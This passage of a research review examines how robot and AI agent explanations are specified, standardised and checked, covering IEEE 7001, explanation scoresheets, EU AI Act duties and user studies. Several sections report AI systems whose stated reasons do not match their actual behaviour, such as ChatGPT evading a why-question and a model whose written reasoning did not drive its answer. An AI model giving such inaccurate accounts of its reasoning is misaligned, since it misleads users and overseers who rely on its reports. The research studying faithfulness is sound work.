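Separate explainers are never marked "no" because builders can add an explainer for whatever is missing, but their actual coverage depends on which explainers exist.

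A language model with access to logs works best for questions about plain facts. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), the model receives a description of what the robot can do and what it has done in the past five minutes. In *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025), it receives the planner's policy, so a farmer working beside the robot can ask, "What is your next action and why?" But of the four approaches, a language model is the most likely to answer even when the data is missing.

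Builders can also combine the approaches. In *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics*, the language model draws its answers from logs that include the output of other explainers, such as heat maps and navigation feedback.

The shares come mostly from scenes in which nothing went wrong, so these totals don't show which categories matter most.

The data column gives the best argument for common requirements, because much of the data would be the same however the robot worked. A BDI agent, a planner and a neural network would all have to record the cooking temperature to report it. Wachowiak and colleagues add that a robot can't assess its own performance properly without knowing what the user expects and how well it usually performs.

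The data needed to answer "why" and "how did you decide" depends more on the architecture. A trained policy has no explicit goals or rejected plans to log. A written requirement can't create them, but it can require the builder to disclose before the sale that the robot won't be able to answer such questions.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The IEEE 7001-2021 standard sets transparency requirements for five groups of people: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, so a robot could score high on the scale for its owner and low on the one for accident investigators.

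Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise the levels for end users:

| Level | What the end user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | General information on how the system works, including any data it uses |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" about specific cases |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation |

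The other groups need different things. Winfield and colleagues explain that the draft's scale for bystanders starts with a system that people are likely to recognize as a machine and that identifies itself when it interacts with them. Higher levels add warnings and information about any data it records. Certifiers start with documents showing how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels may need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests. Investigators need a record of the events before an accident, preferably including the system's internal decisions. Lawyers use all of this and may also want evidence of the company's quality management or an ethical risk assessment.

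Each level describes a property, and an assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has it. Buyers and designers can use the same levels to specify a system that does not exist yet. The drafters based level 1 on what well-designed systems already offered or could easily provide, and deliberately set some higher levels beyond what engineers then knew how to build.

The scales don't depend on how the agent works internally, and a common framework needs that independence. But the end-user levels reflect the interests of XAI researchers more than those of the people in the household study. Why-questions and what-if questions, the subjects of levels 3 and 4, make up only about 14% of the household study's dataset.

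### The Scoresheet for Explainable AI

Winikoff and colleagues designed their scoresheet because IEEE 7001 has few requirements about explanations themselves. In the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system, doctors need interactive information about how the system works and answers to "why?" and "what if?". The assessment does not cover how to tell whether an answer matches the system's actual reason.

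They drew on the standard's five groups, the XAI Question Bank and a study by Hoffman and colleagues, who interviewed people with different roles in AI projects. The study found that people often took on the viewpoint of another role. A developer, for example, might think like a user and then like an auditor, so the scoresheet has no separate section for each group.

| Part | What the assessor records |
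|---|---|
| Basic information | Access to the source code, training data, developers and trusted experts in the field |
| Veracity | Whether the reliability of explanations is low or high, and what the developers did to ensure it |
| Global explanations | Whether there is enough information on how the system works and how well it works |
| Features of local explanations | Whether explanations of particular cases suit the individual, allow follow-up, and indicate confidence and how far they generalise |
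| Concepts | Whether explanations use examples, features, beliefs, events, goals, actions, preferences or values |
| Question types | Past and future: what, why, why not and contrastive; hypothetical: what if, how to get another outcome and what could change without affecting it |
| Automation | Whether the system produces the explanation or a person has to construct some or all of it |

Before filling in the sheet, the assessor identifies who needs explanations, what they want to do with them and what could go wrong, because the answers depend on these things. An elderly person with a care robot needs less detail about its limitations than an agency certifying the robot for sale, so the same manual may be adequate for one but not the other.

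The assessor then questions the developers, reads the documentation and looks at a range of explanations. Some entries require interpretation. For example, "money was available" counts as a belief and "to allow you to catch the bus" as a goal. Reliability is usually high when explanations come directly from the part of the agent that makes the decisions or from a log of what it did. If they come from a separate model that imitates the agent, the developers need to show that it matches the agent.

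Winikoff and colleagues filled in the sheet for six systems, including ChatGPT as a travel adviser. They asked it for an itinerary for Wellington, New Zealand, and then to explain its choices. It handled a wider range of questions than they had expected, but they found no information on whether its explanations reflected its actual reasons. For a service robot that fetches coffee, by contrast, the planner's log supports reliable answers to many questions, but a developer has to construct each answer by hand.

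The ChatGPT transcript also shows that a tick can mean little. When Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT why it had not recommended a café called Kafe Eis, it praised the café's gelato, desserts and location. It conceded that the café "wasn't specifically mentioned in the itinerary", which is true but doesn't explain the omission. An assessor would have to read the reply closely to notice that it hadn't answered the question.

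For a household robot, the sheet would also need separate items for questions about the state of the environment and about how the robot knew something, which together make up 14.5% of the household dataset. The assessor could record these under "other", but a builder using the sheet as a list of requirements might overlook them.

### Refined definitions and legal duties

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) argues that developers need common definitions before they can write testable requirements. It defines an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something in a particular context and for a particular goal. A developer who applies this definition has to specify the group, the context and the goal. For a smart coffee machine, the groups might be its owners, maintenance workers and software developers, who would want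 to know different things about why it stopped.

Their definition of an explainable system allows one system to explain another. For example, someone who gives up after several failed attempts to order coffee might later receive a notification on a smart home app. The coffee machine would then need to record the failure and pass that record to the app, which another company may have made. After applying their definitions and requirements to a traffic management system, Leue and colleagues propose adding correctness to the definition.

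The law is less specific. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies Articles 13 and 86 as the main duties in this area under the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to a meaningful explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken" when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them. A rejected job applicant might have this right, but someone asking why a robot put the eggs in the fridge would not.

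Under the Act's original timetable, most duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Anyone relying on these duties will therefore need to check which date applies to the system.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* argues that meeting such requirements for agents means explaining their plans, choice of tools and the real-world results of their actions, as well as their outputs. But Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke and colleagues that found the Act too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability. A company could not tell from Article 86 alone whether its agent's log was detailed enough.

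### A packet for language-model agents

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) propose a more concrete requirement, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It consists of the explanation itself, the evidence behind it and signs of whether it is reliable. Their two examples show that the same three parts can serve very different systems.

| Part | Program that sorts job adverts | Agent that books a flight |
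|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The words that most influenced the result | A trace linking the agent's stated reasoning to its actions |
| Evidence | The advert, the predicted category and the model's confidence | The user's request, each tool call and its result, documents retrieved and changes to the agent's plan or memory |
| Signs of reliability | Whether the same words remain important after small changes to the advert | Flags for problems such as unsuitable tools, and whether a replay gives consistent results |

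In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues present the packet as a standardised record that can serve several purposes. Their survey lists end users, developers, auditors, regulators and third parties among those who need transparency. An auditor might work through the whole packet, but a customer who wants to know why the agent chose a later flight would need a person or another program to find the relevant step.

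Chaduvula and colleagues tried the flags on an agent that attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks. GPT-5 read the traces without being told which tasks had succeeded, and looked for six kinds of problem. The clearest difference between failed and successful runs was in how often the agent lost track of the state of the task, for example by acting on out-of-date information. GPT-5 flagged this in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These percentages fit totals of 19 failed and 31 successful runs, but the paper elsewhere reports 22 and 28, so the exact figures are uncertain.

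GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool calls more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents can recover from small mistakes. A flag can therefore show a reader where to look in the trace, but it doesn't prove what caused the failure.

A packet can also omit the fact the user needs. In the aquarium example, the teacher would learn about the agent's unwritten assumption only if one of the checks covered unstated assumptions.

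### The checkbox objection

One objection to all these forms is that a completed sheet shows only that a system gives answers, not that they are true or useful. A robot that answered every why-question with "because it was on my task list" might still get a tick. Patel warns that developers may treat explainability as a checkbox, confirming that a system meets its specification without asking whether the specification suits the people who need the explanations.

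Defenders can reply that a good sheet requires evidence as well as ticks. On the scoresheet, the assessor has to record why the explanations are reliable, and a blank there is a warning to buyers. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, had already proposed a similar form for methods that explain predictions. The form covers how a method works, how people use it, how easy its explanations are to understand, how safe it is and how its designers tested it. They also recommend stating whether the form describes the method in theory or a particular implementation, because an implementation can lack useful properties that the method has in theory.

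Patel's remedy is to give people the explanation and ask whether it is adequate. This would expose the robot with the task list, since few people would be satisfied with its answer, but not an explainer that invents a convincing reason. It therefore can't replace checking explanations against the agent's records. Patel also hasn't yet tested the stage at which people receive the explanations.

Requirements can also make builders keep records before anything goes wrong, which is useful regardless of how good the answers are. If a hospital only buys robots that log their sensor readings and decisions, an investigator can check a robot's explanations against those logs.

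It is less clear how consistently people would apply these forms. Only the scoresheet's designers have used it, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether a manual is "adequate" or an explanation's reliability is "high". Winikoff and colleagues propose having people with different roles and levels of experience try the scoresheet.

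## Whether a user study of one agent holds for another built differently

User studies take time and money, so people who build explainers would like to rely on studies of other agents. How safe this is depends on what they want to reuse.

| What is reused | Example | What it needs to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The household questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected | Users in a similar setting who see and know about as much as the original participants did |
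| Scenarios | A robot that makes pancakes | An agent that could face the same situation and act the same way |
| Measuring scales | A list of statements about trust | Statements that make sense for the new agent and its explanations |
| Findings | Contrastive explanations increase trust | All of the above, and an agent that can truthfully give the same explanations |

Winikoff's 2026 experiment on contrastive explanations reuses scenarios and scales from earlier work. Its pancake robot comes from a 2010 study by Broekens and colleagues, and its scales for trust and explanation quality come from Hoffman and colleagues.

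The quality scale was a poor fit for Winikoff's study because its statements are about explanations of how a system works, and the study used them for explanations of single actions. People who had read "I did this because I do not have a mixer" had to rate how well this told them how to use the robot. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, started from a similar scale by Hoffman but reworded the statements for their task and dropped those that did not apply.

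Both papers report high values of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to the different statements on a scale correlate. Winikoff's values were at least 0.8 and Amitai's were above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. This shows that people answered consistently, but it doesn't show that the statements suited the explanations.

### The argument for reusing findings

In many of these studies, participants never learn how the agent works. They read a description of the agent and its actions, and perhaps an explanation. Their answers can depend only on this material and what they already think about machines. If two agents can truthfully give the same explanation in the same situation, a result about that explanation should hold for both.

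Winikoff's experiment fits this argument well. A program generated the explanations from a goal-plan tree, and someone then put them into ordinary English. But the robot was described only as making pancakes in several steps, such as obtaining the ingredients and heating the pan. Participants would have read the same words if the robot had been a planner or a neural network.

The argument depends heavily on the agent giving its explanation truthfully. A BDI agent can truthfully say that it mixed the batter by hand because it had no mixer if its log shows that the missing mixer ruled out the other plan. A planner can truthfully say the same if it would have used a mixer when one was available. A trained policy that always mixes by hand could produce the same sentence, but it would be false. Readers would presumably trust it just as much, so the finding about trust would carry over to the policy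 even though the trust would be misplaced.

Results about opinions also carry over more easily than results about understanding. Suppose a study asks people what the robot will do once it has a mixer. Anyone who has read the explanation will probably say it will use the mixer. That answer is right for the BDI agent but wrong for the policy, even though both groups read the same explanation.

Finally, a study tests a few explanations that researchers have chosen, while a working explainer generates its own, some of which are long, irrelevant or wrong. Even if the tested explanations would have the same effect coming from another agent, that agent's explainer might rarely produce them.

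### Contrastive, full or no explanation

Winikoff recruited adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to three groups. Everyone read three scenarios about the pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations of what the agent did, another received contrastive explanations, and the third received none.

In one scenario, the robot has put the ingredients in a bowl and mixes them by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and does not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation mentions only the missing mixer.

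Of the 161 people who responded, Winikoff removed 30 who failed at least one attention check and another 27 whose answers to a single question about trust differed too much from their answers on the longer trust scale. This left 104 people, about 35 per group. The table gives their median trust on the longer scale, which runs from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Search-and-rescue drone |
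|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The full-explanation row has two values because two passages in the paper give the medians in opposite orders. They are the lowest either way. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042), but neither kind produced significantly different trust from no explanation. The experiment therefore supports choosing a contrastive explanation over a full one, but it does not show that explaining an action increases trust.

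Full explanations even seemed to do some harm. In two scenarios, participants who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done what it should than those who had read no explanation (p = 0.010 and 0.012). In two other scenarios, participants who had read contrastive explanations were more confident of this than those who had read full ones. Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or complex can reduce confidence.

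The groups that received explanations did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail. Contrastive explanations improved people's sense of understanding in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041), which could easily be chance. If there were no real effect and the six tests were independent, the probability of at least one result with p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

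### Preferences that changed with the scenario

At the end of the survey, all participants saw both explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred. They tended to prefer the contrastive explanation for the first two pancake scenarios, but the full one for the third pancake scenario and the first drone scenario. They showed no significant preference in the other two scenarios, and in one of these the answers split into two groups.

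Winikoff attributes the result in the third scenario to people having a different foil in mind. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula". The foil was tossing the pancake, so the filter removed the fact that the first side was ready. Someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have wanted that fact.

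The first drone scenario seems to have the same problem. The drone had accepted a request to guide a first responder, but its battery was low, so it flew towards a charging station. Most people would probably want to know why it did not go to the responder. But the contrastive explanation covered only why it did not start charging straight away, which was that it had not reached the station. Only the full explanation mentioned the low battery.

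These preferences changed between scenarios even though the robot and the procedure that produced the explanations stayed the same. A builder who had seen only the first two pancake scenarios would have made the wrong prediction about the third. Differences between scenarios are therefore also an obstacle to reusing a finding, and they may be a larger one than differences in architecture.

Several details of the experiment also limit how far its results apply to other agents. None of the 12 explanations mentions a preference, although Winikoff's earlier surveys suggested that people like explanations that do. In two drone scenarios, the drone is delivering supplies, but the full explanation refers to "a task to guide the first responder". This apparent mistake could have lowered trust for reasons unrelated to length. Removing people for inconsistent answers about trust is also risky when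 trust is the main outcome, because the explanations might have affected who was removed.

Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so higher trust was appropriate. The experiment cannot show whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a robot that was making mistakes. A builder would need to know this before using such explanations in a driverless car.

Whether the results hold also depends on the audience. People who trusted technology more in general also trusted the two systems more, with correlations of 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone. About 70% of the participants were under 35, so care home residents might rate the same explanations quite differently.

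### Trained driving policies

Winikoff reports that the study by Amitai and colleagues also found a difference between the explanations people prefer and those that work. The agents in that study were three policies trained to drive a simulated car on a motorway, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which of two rewards influenced a policy more.

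One explanation was a video showing the car's actual path beside the path it would have taken after its second-best action. Another was a bar chart splitting the policy's expected reward for an action into its three sources. Some participants saw both together, and a control group saw only clips of the car driving.

| Explanation | Correct answers, first study (115 people) | Correct answers, second study (49 people) |
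|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | Not tested |
| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward chart | 45% | 48% |
| Video and chart | 64% | 63% |

In the second study, everyone used all three explanations and then ranked them. Of the 49 participants, 28 ranked the video first, although it led to the fewest correct answers. The combination led to the most, but 26 participants ranked it last. They always saw it after the other two, so they may have been tired by then. Its advantage in accuracy is better supported, because the first study also found it and gave each person only one kind of explanation.

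Amitai and colleagues describe the video and the chart as better than random when each is used alone. This is puzzling, because guessing between two rewards should be correct about 50% of the time unless participants had other options.

The study does support Winikoff's general point that builders should not choose explanations by popularity alone. But it did not measure trust in the agent, and its results suggest the opposite about length. The combination contained the most information and worked best, whereas Winikoff's shorter explanations did better than the longer ones.

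The explanations also depend on how the agent is built. The reward chart requires a network trained with a separate output for each kind of reward. A BDI agent normally has no such rewards to divide up, so findings about the chart cannot apply to it. The video requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and make the agent take a different action. A builder of a BDI agent could still reuse the driving scenes or ask participants the same questions about what the agent prioritises.

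### Health advice for children

The other study that Winikoff compares with his own is *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019). For two and a half to three months, children aged six to 14 used a virtual robot designed to help them manage their type 1 diabetes. Kaptein's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (2020), gives the details.

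The robot showed each child a list of four activities, such as a quiz or a video, and recommended the one at the top. Sometimes it gave no reason. At other times it said what it wanted the child to learn, or that it would be happy if the child learned it. Children followed 23% of the recommendations without an explanation and 9% of those with one.

Winikoff likens this to his own finding that full explanations can be worse than none. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Kaptein analysed data from 47 children, but only 15 contributed to this comparison. Neither type of explanation differed significantly from none after correction for multiple tests. The difference became clear (p = 0.011) only when Kaptein combined the two types in an additional test. Explanations had no detectable effect on how long children continued a quiz or how often they asked for another tip.

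The explanations may also have been unhelpful. An activity could serve many learning goals, and the program picked one at random to mention. A child who already knew how to recognise low blood sugar might reasonably skip a quiz that promised to teach it. Kaptein offers this as one possible reason for the result, and another is that the children became stubborn.

Kaptein also suggests that children may have ignored the longer text and picked activities more or less at random, but this is hard to reconcile with the numbers. A child choosing at random from four activities would pick the top one 25% of the time, which is close to the rate without explanations and far above 9%. Closing the list also counted as a refusal, which would lower the random rate, but children would have had to close it very often to account for the difference.

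The three studies differed in their explanations, audiences and outcomes as well as their agents, so neither their agreements nor their disagreements can be attributed to architecture. Winikoff measured trust, Amitai and colleagues measured correct answers, and Kaptein measured whether children followed advice. A better test would have people use two agents that do the same job but are built differently, each with its own explainer, and would measure the results on the same scales.

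### Whether people explain cars and drivers in the same terms

Reusing a finding is safer if people think about different agents in much the same way. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, tested this with animated driving scenes. They asked 54 people to explain what a blue car did, and told half of them that it was self-driving. Another 382 people then rated 986 of the explanations.

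The label made no detectable difference to how much the explanations mentioned goals or intentions, or to how good the raters thought they were. Even when asked only to describe the car's actions, people used phrases that imply a purpose, such as "in order to" or "wait to", in 38% of their descriptions.

However, the researchers varied the label only for the people who wrote the explanations. The raters all answered questions about a self-driving car. The study therefore shows that people write similar explanations for human and automated driving, but not that they would judge the same explanation the same way if they thought a person was driving.

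In a related experiment, Kaptein found a small difference between how people explain a robot's behaviour and a human's. People watched films of either a humanoid robot or a human actor coping with a distressing situation, and explained the behaviour in their own words. The vocabulary was largely the same, but about a quarter of the explanations for the robot had no emotional content, compared with about a fifth for the human.

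The listener can matter more than the agent's design. In another of Kaptein's studies, with 19 children and 19 adults, the adults preferred explanations based on a robot's goals over those based on its beliefs more strongly than the children did. A result from adults may therefore not hold for children, even with the same robot.

The results of Gyevnar and colleagues seem to conflict with Winikoff's. Gyevnar's raters preferred longer explanations and explanations that mentioned the car's goals. Winikoff's six contrastive explanations led to more trust than the full ones, even though they are shorter and all omit the agent's goals.

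Part of the conflict comes from the scales the studies used. Gyevnar and colleagues mainly measured the quality of the explanation, and Winikoff found no difference in quality. On trust, Gyevnar and colleagues asked whether an explanation helped people judge when to trust the car, while Winikoff asked whether people trusted the system.

The two papers also use the word "contrastive" in different senses. In their instructions, Gyevnar and colleagues used it for explanations of how events could have turned out differently, such as what the car would have done if there had been no pedestrians. Raters liked these counterfactual explanations less than the others. Winikoff's contrastive explanations answer the question "why X instead of Y?" The prompt that Gyevnar and colleagues used to elicit purposes was closer to this, because it asked why the car "took these actions over different actions".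 The papers tested different things, though a reader comparing only their terms would conclude that they disagree about contrastive explanations.

### Question collections as benchmarks

Users' questions carry over between architectures more easily than findings do. Wachowiak and colleagues' participants wrote questions in response to what robots did on screen or in a report, and most of them would have asked the same things however the robots worked. Each question in the collection is linked to its scene, so a builder can select those that suit a cooking robot or a cleaning robot.

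Wachowiak and colleagues intended the collection partly as a benchmark for question-answering systems, and used it this way in their follow-up, *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics*. The follow-up's benchmark tests whether a system finds the right evidence for an answer, but not whether the final answer is correct or whether a user would understand it.

A benchmark also needs correct answers, and the collection contains only questions. The video clips come without the robots' logs, so a builder would have to record new runs and write answers for them. Some questions would not fit the new runs. For example, "What about the bathroom floors?" makes sense only if the robot has just reported mopping another floor. The builder could drop such questions, or keep a few to test whether the explainer detects a false assumption.

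The correct answer may depend on what the agent records. If someone asks what temperature a robot cooked the food at, the right answer might be a number for one robot and "I didn't record it" for another. A benchmark that gives credit only for a number would reward the second robot for guessing. Builders can compare how many questions two robots answer, but they should count "I didn't record it" separately from wrong answers.

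The wording of the questions is useful with any robot. In the collection, 67% address the robot directly, but 30% refer to it or its surroundings in the third person, as in "Why did it flip the waffle at the end?" A few are written from the user's point of view, such as "What items do we have to make a meal?" An explainer tested only on questions that begin "Why did you" could handle the last two kinds poorly.

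### Language models as stand-in participants

A language model can read the same description and explanation as a participant and fill in the same survey within seconds. The AXIS study of simulated driving similarly used Claude 3.5 to rate explanations and predict what a vehicle would do. Researchers can compare many explanations this way with little effort, but the scores are a useful guide to users only if people would respond the same way.

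One way to find out is to give a model the material from a completed study and compare its answers with the participants'. The driving explanations from Gyevnar and colleagues would suit this, because each has ratings from five to seven people. But the ratings are public, so a model's training data may include them. New explanations with new human ratings would be a fairer test.

Results that surprised researchers would also be important to include. Winikoff predicted that explanations would increase confidence in the system, but found that full explanations sometimes reduced it. Researchers often claim that explanations build trust, and a model trained on their papers might simply reproduce that claim.

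Matching the average answer would not be enough either. In the drone scenario where people split into two camps, a model that always answered "no preference" would come close to the average but represent neither camp. Success on short surveys also would not justify using a model in place of the children in Kaptein's study, who received the robot's advice over weeks and could grow bored with it.

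## How to check explanations when agents differ inside

Surveys measure what readers think of an explanation, but users also need to know whether it is right. One check is whether the explanation is faithful to how the agent produced its behaviour. A separate check is whether it helps users do something, such as predict what the agent will do or notice when it has made a mistake.

An explanation can pass one of the two checks, faithfulness and usefulness for prediction, and fail the other. Suppose a cleaning robot avoids the hall in the afternoon and tells its owner that it keeps out while the baby is asleep there. It actually keeps out because low sun through the hall window dazzles its camera. The answer is false, but on most days it helps the owner predict correctly that the hall will still be dirty at four o'clock. The answer fails on a cloudy afternoon, when the robot drives in while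 the baby is sleeping. If the robot had instead listed the thousands of brightness values that made its software reject the route, the answer would have been faithful but useless to the owner.

### What to compare an explanation with

Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires evidence of what caused the agent's behaviour. This evidence is called the ground truth, and the best available kind depends on the agent's architecture.

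| Agent | Ground truth | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI agent | The decision log | Look up whether the robot believed it had no mixer when it chose to mix by hand | The log may omit preferences |
| Planner | A rerun with one thing changed | Add a mixer to the planning problem and see whether the plan changes | Several plans may be equally good |
| Modular robot | A deliberately introduced fault | Block the robot's path and see whether the explanation mentions it | It covers only faults that someone thought of |
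| Trained policy | Held-out behaviour, meaning runs the explainer has not seen, or a rerun from an edited state | Compare the explanation's predictions with new runs | Held-out runs show what the agent does but not why |
| Language-model agent | A rerun with one thing changed in the prompt or transcript | Remove an instruction and see whether the agent still makes the same choice | The agent may act differently each time anyway |

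Love and colleagues' test of their home robot used introduced faults, while the reliability score for policy graphs uses no held-out runs.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates reruns for language models. One model looks for odd behaviour in another and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from the model Gemma 3 stated that a function in a piece of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min", had led to the mistake. After CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained it.

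Researchers can also change an agent's written reasoning and rerun it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an agent to start from the premise that humans are not causing climate change. The agent's final answer was still almost identical to the original (a similarity score of 0.97), so the written reasoning had not determined the answer.

### Why the scores are not comparable

These checks measure different things. A check against a log gives the share of statements that match an entry, so an explainer could get a perfect score by repeating trivial entries. A check against introduced faults gives the share of answers that name the fault, and a rerun gives the share of predictions that come true. A robot that scores 97% on introduced faults does not necessarily explain itself better than one that scores 50% on reruns.

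Even two scores that both come from rerunning the agent can mean different things. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of three trained policies in Crafter, an open-world game. One policy looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. A language model read each explanation and wrote five predictions about what the policy would do if the scene changed. The researchers then made those changes and ran the policy to check the predictions. The best existing method scored 0.20 out of 1.

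They also tested explanations of programs that classify people from tables of data, for example by whether they have diabetes. A language model with no access to the programs' workings scored 0.74. Guessing would score 0.5, because the predictions were only about whether a change would raise or lower a probability. The model could also use general knowledge, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes, so its score does not mean that it explained these programs better. When the researchers removed the most important feature from a program that predicts reoffending and retrained it, the model's score for that program fell from 0.78 to 0.54.

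Kim and colleagues add that they derive their predictions from each explanation's own claims, so the test may be easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims than for a more ambitious one. Measurement errors can also distort a score. In Wang's poker study, the program that read the agents' free text often recorded the last action mentioned as the agent's decision, even if the agent had mentioned it only in passing.

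### A check that works for any agent

One check needs no particular kind of log or internal structure:

1. Draw from the explanation a prediction about a changed situation.
2. Write the prediction down before running the agent.
3. Make the change and run the agent, several times if its behaviour varies.
4. Compare the prediction with what the agent did.

Counterfactual simulatability is how well a person who has read an explanation can predict what the agent does in other cases.

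The following example uses invented numbers. Three care robots do the same job, but one is a BDI agent, one runs on a trained policy and one is a language-model agent. Each has brought its user water instead of tea and explained why. One reason the BDI robot gave was that the kettle was in use, which implies that it would have brought tea if the kettle had been free.

To check faithfulness, the researchers choose 20 changed situations and use the same ones for all three robots. In some, the kettle is free or the user asks at a different time of day. In others, they change something that should not matter, such as the colour of the cup. Someone who does not know how the robots behave reads each explanation and writes down whether it implies water or tea in each situation, skipping any it does not cover. The researchers run each robot ten times in each situation and count its more frequent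 choice as the correct answer.

In the test of usefulness, 100 people per robot predict the same 20 choices. Everyone sees what the robot originally did, but only half read its explanation.

| Robot (invented data) | Correct predictions implied by the explanation | People's accuracy without it | People's accuracy with it | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDI agent | 18 of 18 | 60% | 62% | 0.05 |
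| Trained policy | 12 of 15 | 60% | 76% | 0.40 |
| Language-model agent | 8 of 16 | 70% | 55% | −0.50 |

The last column uses a formula from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the explanation allowed perfect prediction, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative gain means it misled people. For the trained policy, the gain is (0.76 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.40.

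In this example, the BDI robot's explanation is faithful but barely helps, perhaps because it is too long for people to apply. Its builders should shorten it. The trained policy's explanation is less accurate but much more useful. The language-model agent's explanation is no better than chance, and people who believed it did worse than those who never saw it. Without the group that saw no explanation, 55% would have looked like a small success, since guessing gives 50%. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend including such a group in every study.

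An explainer can also run this kind of check before the user sees the answer. Kim and colleagues built FAX, a system in which a language model drafts an explanation, splits it into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the scene and running the policy. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail. In Crafter, this raised the faithfulness score from 0.17 to 0.46, while asking the model to reflect on its draft without running tests raised it only to 0.18. The explanations were about equally fluent in all three versions, so a reader could not have told from their fluency which to believe. FAX processed about 2.6 times as much text as the version without tests. No people took part in the evaluation.

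### Where the common check can go wrong

A true explanation can lead to a false prediction when an action has two causes that are each sufficient. If the kettle was in use and the tea had also run out, freeing the kettle would not get the user any tea. The researchers would have to free the kettle and restock the tea to see an effect.

A false explanation can also lead to a true prediction, as with the cleaning robot on sunny afternoons. The tests therefore have to include situations where the likely explanations predict different behavior. Moving the baby to another room on a sunny day would do this, because the robot would still avoid the hall.

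Readers' predictions about the situations must also depend on the stated reason and not on other knowledge. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and gives a comparison of their weights as the reason. Asking how the model would compare a pea and a dollar bill mostly tests whether the reader knows what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

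If an agent behaves partly at random, even a perfect explanation cannot predict everything it does. Mayne and colleagues estimated that the highest possible normalised gain was 78% for one language model and 91% for another. Both models' explanations achieved about 35%, so randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

To deal with randomness, Karvonen and colleagues count a change as a cause if it shifts the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant if it shifts the rate by 15 points or less. They leave out changes in between.

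The check also requires rerunning the agent. When that is impossible, an explainer can only mark its claims as untested.

### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

Mayne and colleagues applied the check to 18 language models. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

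For each model, however, roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The predictors in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 people as well. Participants saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly, and the follow-up whether some birds fly. Participants predicted without GPT-4's explanation in the first phase and with it in the second.

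Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Accuracy rose most, by six percentage points, when the follow-up question added background facts, and rose little or not at all when a language model had written the follow-up. Since the explanations came in the second phase, practice could also have contributed to both increases.

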